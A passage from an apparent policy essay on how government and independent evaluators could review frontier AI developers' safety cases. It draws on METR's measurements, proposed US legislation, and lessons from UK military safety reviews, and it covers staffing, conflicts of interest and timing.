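The product is also harder to inspect. An official who doubted the Nimrod safety case could have gone to RAF Kinloss and looked inside the aircraft. Anthropic's August report covers a model the company had not released, and outsiders can't test such a model without the company's permission. The developer may also be using stronger models internally than any the reviewer has, including to write the safety case.

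Even with access, reviewers are running out of suitable tests. METR measures a model partly by its "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, but The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

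Military equipment can stay in service for decades, which gives reviewers time to learn about it, but a newer AI model can appear before the review of an older one is finished. METR tested an early version of Mythos in March 2026, the same month it began reviewing the argument about Opus 4.6, and that review did not cover Mythos. The time horizon of the best models had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November review of Anthropic's August report appeared nearly four months after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. At that rate of doubling, the newest models by then could have handled tasks about twice as long as those the reviewed models could handle.

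### Quick recruitment and AI tools

The speed of change gives a new regulator one advantage, because reviewing large language models is such new work that nobody has long experience of it. An experienced submarine designer takes many years to replace, but a capable researcher can become a leading AI expert in a few years, and a government can hire someone who already is one. The UK institute grew out of a taskforce set up in 2023, and within about a year it had recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

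Oversight bodies may find it harder to keep qualified staff than to hire them, because developers can offer high salaries, shares and access to the newest models. Researchers who leave industry also start to lose touch with how companies train their systems. The British Energy auditors warned of a similar problem with specialists who stop practising. Moving people between companies and government would keep their knowledge current, but it would give officials a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

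AI could let a small team examine more evidence. METR used free access to Anthropic's models during its November study, mostly for data analysis. Such access helps reviewers work through large amounts of internal data, but it also makes them rely on a tool supplied by the company they are reviewing. Reviewers would be wise to repeat some of the important results by hand or with another developer's model. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, which may catch mistakes but cannot count as an independent opinion.

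AI tools seem weakest at the judgement reviewers most need. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are hard, and models may succeed at them before long. For now, AI is better at helping a reviewer find a miscounted survey answer than at deciding whether a survey was the right evidence.

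### Who should employ the evaluators?

In late 2026 the American debate is largely about who should review developers' safety cases. On 19 November three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

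The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before a company released them or used them internally, so the tests would cover models that outsiders never see. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues report that two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would instead rely on independent verification organisations.

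Evaluators inside an AI company could learn about problems from ordinary conversations and see data that nobody had thought to request. The MoD's staff at the Barrow shipyard once did a similar job. After the ministry cut most of them, it was slow to discover that the Astute programme was in trouble.

The evaluators could also come to depend on the company. It would control their computer access, explain its systems to them and perhaps employ them later. After a year among its engineers, they might share the engineers' assumptions, as QinetiQ's staff may have shared the belief that the Nimrod was safe. Congress could reduce this danger by having evaluators report to a technical team outside the company and making them wait before taking a job at the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, although moving them too often would recreate the short postings that weakened the MoD. The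 outside team would need enough expertise to notice when an evaluator had stopped asking hard questions.

Other proposals would let developers hire their reviewers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

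That condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator paid the same whatever it finds may still want the next contract. The regulator could choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers, so that the evaluator would not lose the developer's business by writing a harsh report. The regulator would then have to recognise good evaluators, as the MoD has to with its safety advisers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). Independence requires more than refusing payment. Anthropic paid METR nothing but still decided what METR could see and publish.

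Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold over those 18 months. Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would need to recruit evaluators and work out what to test. Congress could shorten the delay by paying for recruitment before the legal duties begin, and the new evaluators could practise on models that companies have already released.
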